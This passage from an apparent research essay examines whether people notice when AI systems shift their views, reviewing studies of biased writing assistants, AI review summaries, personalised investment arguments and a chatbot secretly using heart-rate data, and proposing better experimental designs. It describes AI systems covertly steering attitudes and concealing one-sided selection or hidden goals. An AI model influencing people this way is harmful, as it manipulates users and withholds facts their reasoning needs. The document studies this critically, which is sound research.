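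The researchers then asked the people with an assistant whether it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". About 34 percent agreed when the assistant shared their opinion and about 20 percent when it didn't. The researchers concluded that the assistant's influence was at least partly subconscious and that people were often unaware of it. Later work has repeated this conclusion. *Reactive Writers* (2026), for example, cites the study as showing a change in attitudes that users often didn't know about.

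The percentages don't establish that people failed to notice a change in their views. The favourable assistant raised the share who approved of social media by 10 points, which could happen if only ten people in 100 changed their answer, and more than that reported influence. The question also didn't separate influence on a person's view from influence on her post, and she could use the assistant's argument in the post without changing her view. People who already agreed with the assistant had less room to move but reported more influence, perhaps because they had accepted more of its suggestions.

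In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. Attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and the researchers again describe most participants as unaware.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) compared what moved people with what they thought had helped them. In the study, 278 Americans rated four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product from its description, again after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after seeing four of the reviews. Half saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers measured each source's influence as the change in rating right after people saw it, counted as positive if it went in the direction of the summary or reviews. People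 then ranked the sources by how helpful they had been.

Wang and colleagues report that people ranked the AI summary as more influential than the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but that it had more influence in 27 to 28 percent. People correctly identified the more influential source about two-thirds of the time. Most of their errors were cases where they credited the reviews but the summary had influenced them more.

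The size of the gap is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give the same figure, 27 to 28 percent, for the share of cases in which the summary moved people more and for the share in which it did so but they still ranked the reviews higher. Both can be right only if nobody ranked the summary higher when it moved them more. Adding the cases in which people ranked the summary higher and the researchers counted that ranking as correct would raise the first share to as much as 39 percent, depending on how the researchers treated ties. Ties matter because ratings often didn't change at all.

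The ranking also asked about helpfulness, which isn't the same as influence. Suppose someone rates the camera 3 out of 5, raises that to 5 after a glowing AI summary, and then reads four glowing reviews. The summary gets credit for two points and the reviews for none, because her rating can't go any higher. She may still correctly say that the reviews helped more, if they convinced her that the summary was right. If she had read the reviews first, they would have received the credit. This could explain some of the mismatch, since the summary had much more influence when people saw it first. Wang and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

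Another September 2026 experiment found that people did report being influenced when the AI influenced them more. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 American investors rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to defend by rotating through the six possible orders, regardless of the participant's own ranking. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income or values, without adding evidence about the companies. Separately, it matched its writing style to the personalities of half of all participants.

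Of those who received arguments about their own lives, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others. They also rated the AI's influence on them higher, at an average of 5.20 out of 7 versus 4.46. Matching people's style had no reliable effect on their rankings and left self-assessed influence almost unchanged (4.86 versus 4.79). So at group level, self-assessed influence rose only with the treatment that changed people's rankings. But neither treatment detectably changed how people rated the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence or correctness, so a company that surveyed only users' opinions of its chatbot would have missed the effect.

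### Why the results point both ways

The stock experiment made change unusually easy to see. During the conversation, the screen showed each person's original ranking beside the AI's, so someone who had swapped two companies would hardly have missed it. The writers in the 2023 study had not recorded an opinion before they started, so they had no earlier answer to compare their view with.

The studies also asked different questions. Rahman and colleagues asked people directly about the AI's influence on their decisions and rankings, and whether they had taken the AI into account. People can take advice into account without changing their ranking, which may be why self-assessed influence averaged about 4.8 out of 7 although more than half of the participants changed nothing.

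A match between groups doesn't mean that individuals know how far they moved. People whose first ranking differed more from the AI's moved further toward it (a correlation of 0.40), partly because they had more room to do so. But they hardly reported more influence (a correlation of 0.12, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.24). People who agreed with the AI from the start may have felt influenced because it reassured them, but even then the reports would be a poor guide to who had moved.

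Other research also finds a gap between what people feel and what researchers measure. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot that sometimes secretly received data on their heart rate and pupils. They rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. After the researchers revealed the sensing, this advantage fell to 0.33 points, while the data's effect on people's attitudes did not detectably change. With so few people, a real change could easily have gone undetected, and the disclosure always came halfway through, when people may also have been tired of arguing. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people who received facts about recycling or public transport through a text-based game reported learning less than people who read an essay, but scored higher on a quiz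 24 hours later.

### From "nobody reported it" to "it bypassed their reasoning"

Researchers and commentators sometimes treat missing reports of influence as a sign of manipulation. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing-assistant studies, told Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realise that chatbots are pushing them to think in a certain way, and called it "the subtlest of manipulations". Spelled out, the argument runs:

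1. The AI changed people's views.
2. Most people did not report that it had influenced them.
3. Therefore, the people whose views changed were unaware of the influence.
4. Influence that people are unaware of bypasses their reasoning.
5. Therefore, the AI bypassed their reasoning.

If the conclusion is right, the influence is manipulation as Akbulut and colleagues define it.

A randomised experiment can show that the AI changed views on average, but not that the people whose views changed are the ones who reported no influence. In the 2023 study, the minority who said the assistant had affected them was large enough to include everyone who changed their answer. There is no evidence that it included all of them, but that possibility has to be ruled out before concluding that some people were influenced without noticing.

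Someone who changed her mind but reported no influence may still have been aware of it. She may have noticed at the time and forgotten, or felt embarrassed to admit that software had persuaded her. She may also have understood the question differently. A writer who found a suggestion useful might deny that it "changed" her thinking because she believes she would have thought of the point herself. Answers can also depend on when researchers ask. In the choice-blindness experiments, more people reported a swap later than at the time.

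The weakest step is inferring that an influence bypassed people's reasoning because they were unaware of it. Suppose an AI assistant suggests to a writer that social media helps people with rare illnesses find each other. She thinks about this, remembers a cousin for whom it was true, and becomes more favourable to social media. A month later she still holds the view for that reason but has forgotten where she first read it. She is unaware of the AI's influence, even though she reasoned about its argument. People forget the sources of most of what they know, including what they learned from good teachers.

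Awareness of influence doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. In the stock experiment, people who received personalised arguments reported more influence, but they still moved toward a ranking that the AI defended only because it was next in the researchers' rotation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognise influence without resisting it.

Defenders of the argument can answer that the writer reasoned soundly from a biased selection of points. The assistant offered her the rare-illness point and left out cyberbullying and addiction. She judged each suggestion fairly, but she didn't know that they all came from one side, so she had no reason to look for the other. The political experiments described earlier support this reply, since people who learned of a chatbot's hidden goal changed their views less, which suggests that others would have used this information if they had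 known it. Jakesch and colleagues add that the assistant affected people's posts equally from the first sentence to the last, whereas good arguments should convince people gradually. But a person can accept a suggested first sentence without being convinced of anything, so the pattern in the posts is weak evidence of how attitudes changed.

The reply shows that secret influence can be wrong even when people think about every argument they read. But it replaces the claim that the AI bypassed people's reasoning with the claim that it hid a fact their reasoning needed. The second claim depends on whether people noticed that the suggestions were one-sided, not on whether they felt influenced. In the 2023 study, which has stronger figures on that question, only 10 percent of people noticed the imbalance when the assistant agreed with them, and 30 percent noticed it when the assistant disagreed.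 Those figures support a complaint about concealment, and would do so even if every writer had known exactly how far her view had moved.

### Asking people to recall their earlier view

If people don't remember what they used to think, they can't tell how far their view has moved. Researchers can test this by recording a first rating and later asking people what it was. Suppose a woman rated a policy at 45, now rates it at 55, and recalls her first rating as 53. She believes her rating rose by 2 points, although it rose by 10.

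In a 1973 experiment, George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high-school students discuss busing pupils to desegregate schools, with a trained student arguing against their position. Afterwards, the students remembered their original opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been.

Random assignment makes the test possible even without a first rating, because any difference between the groups' recollections must come from the treatment or from chance. Jakesch and colleagues asked people at the end what they had thought about social media before the task, and found that the assistants had shifted these recollections by 14 percent of a standard deviation and people's current views by about 20 percent. If the two figures are comparable, people's memories of their earlier views had shifted roughly two-thirds as much as their current views. This is better evidence that people misjudge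 how far their views have moved than their answers about whether the assistant had changed their thinking.

Asking people to recall their earlier view is a limited test of whether they noticed it change. Someone asked ten minutes later may remember that she answered 45 without remembering why, so researchers should wait at least a few days. Even if she recalls her earlier view wrongly, she may have noticed the change when it happened. Comparing recalled and recorded views also can't show whether good arguments or hidden tactics moved her.

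### Asking how much other people moved

Researchers can also ask participants how far their own views moved and how far they think others' views moved in the same experiment. Suppose participants say, on average, that they moved 3 points and others moved 12, while the measured average is 10. The two average answers can't both be right, because everyone in the group is one of the "others". This gap would show that participants know the AI is persuasive but think they are exceptions. People commonly see biases in others' judgment that they miss in their own, which psychologists call the bias blind spot.

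Participants' estimates of others may come from a general belief that people are gullible, though, rather than from anything they noticed in the conversation. A third group that only reads transcripts could help separate these explanations. If readers guess a participant's movement as accurately as she does, her report contains no special knowledge of her own mind. Nisbett and Wilson relied on this comparison. If participants do better than readers, they have some access to their own change. Neither result would show whether the change was reasonable.

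### Letting people revise after full disclosure

A third design shows each person her first rating, the AI's instructions and the best arguments the AI left out, then lets her answer again. If she returns to her earlier view, she presumably rejects the AI's influence on it. If she keeps the new one, she has at least had the chance to reconsider it with the missing information. The design needs the omitted arguments because without them she would still be judging from a one-sided selection.

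In the bookshop experiment, shoppers learned which books were sponsored and could then give up their book for a dollar. Some did, but most kept their book. A rating of a policy would be easier to interpret, because people could move part of the way back to their earlier rating instead of choosing between two options.

People may still revise to please the researchers or to look independent. A control group that receives the same opposing arguments after a neutral chat would show how far those arguments move people by themselves. Keeping the new view is ambiguous too, since choice blindness suggests that people will defend an opinion simply because they believe it is theirs. Telling them that the opinion came partly from an AI might weaken that tendency, but the wish to seem consistent could sustain it. Revision also measures what people think once they know everything, so it can't show what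 they knew before. Someone who keeps her view may have been aware of the AI's influence all along, or may have just learned of it and decided that the arguments were good.
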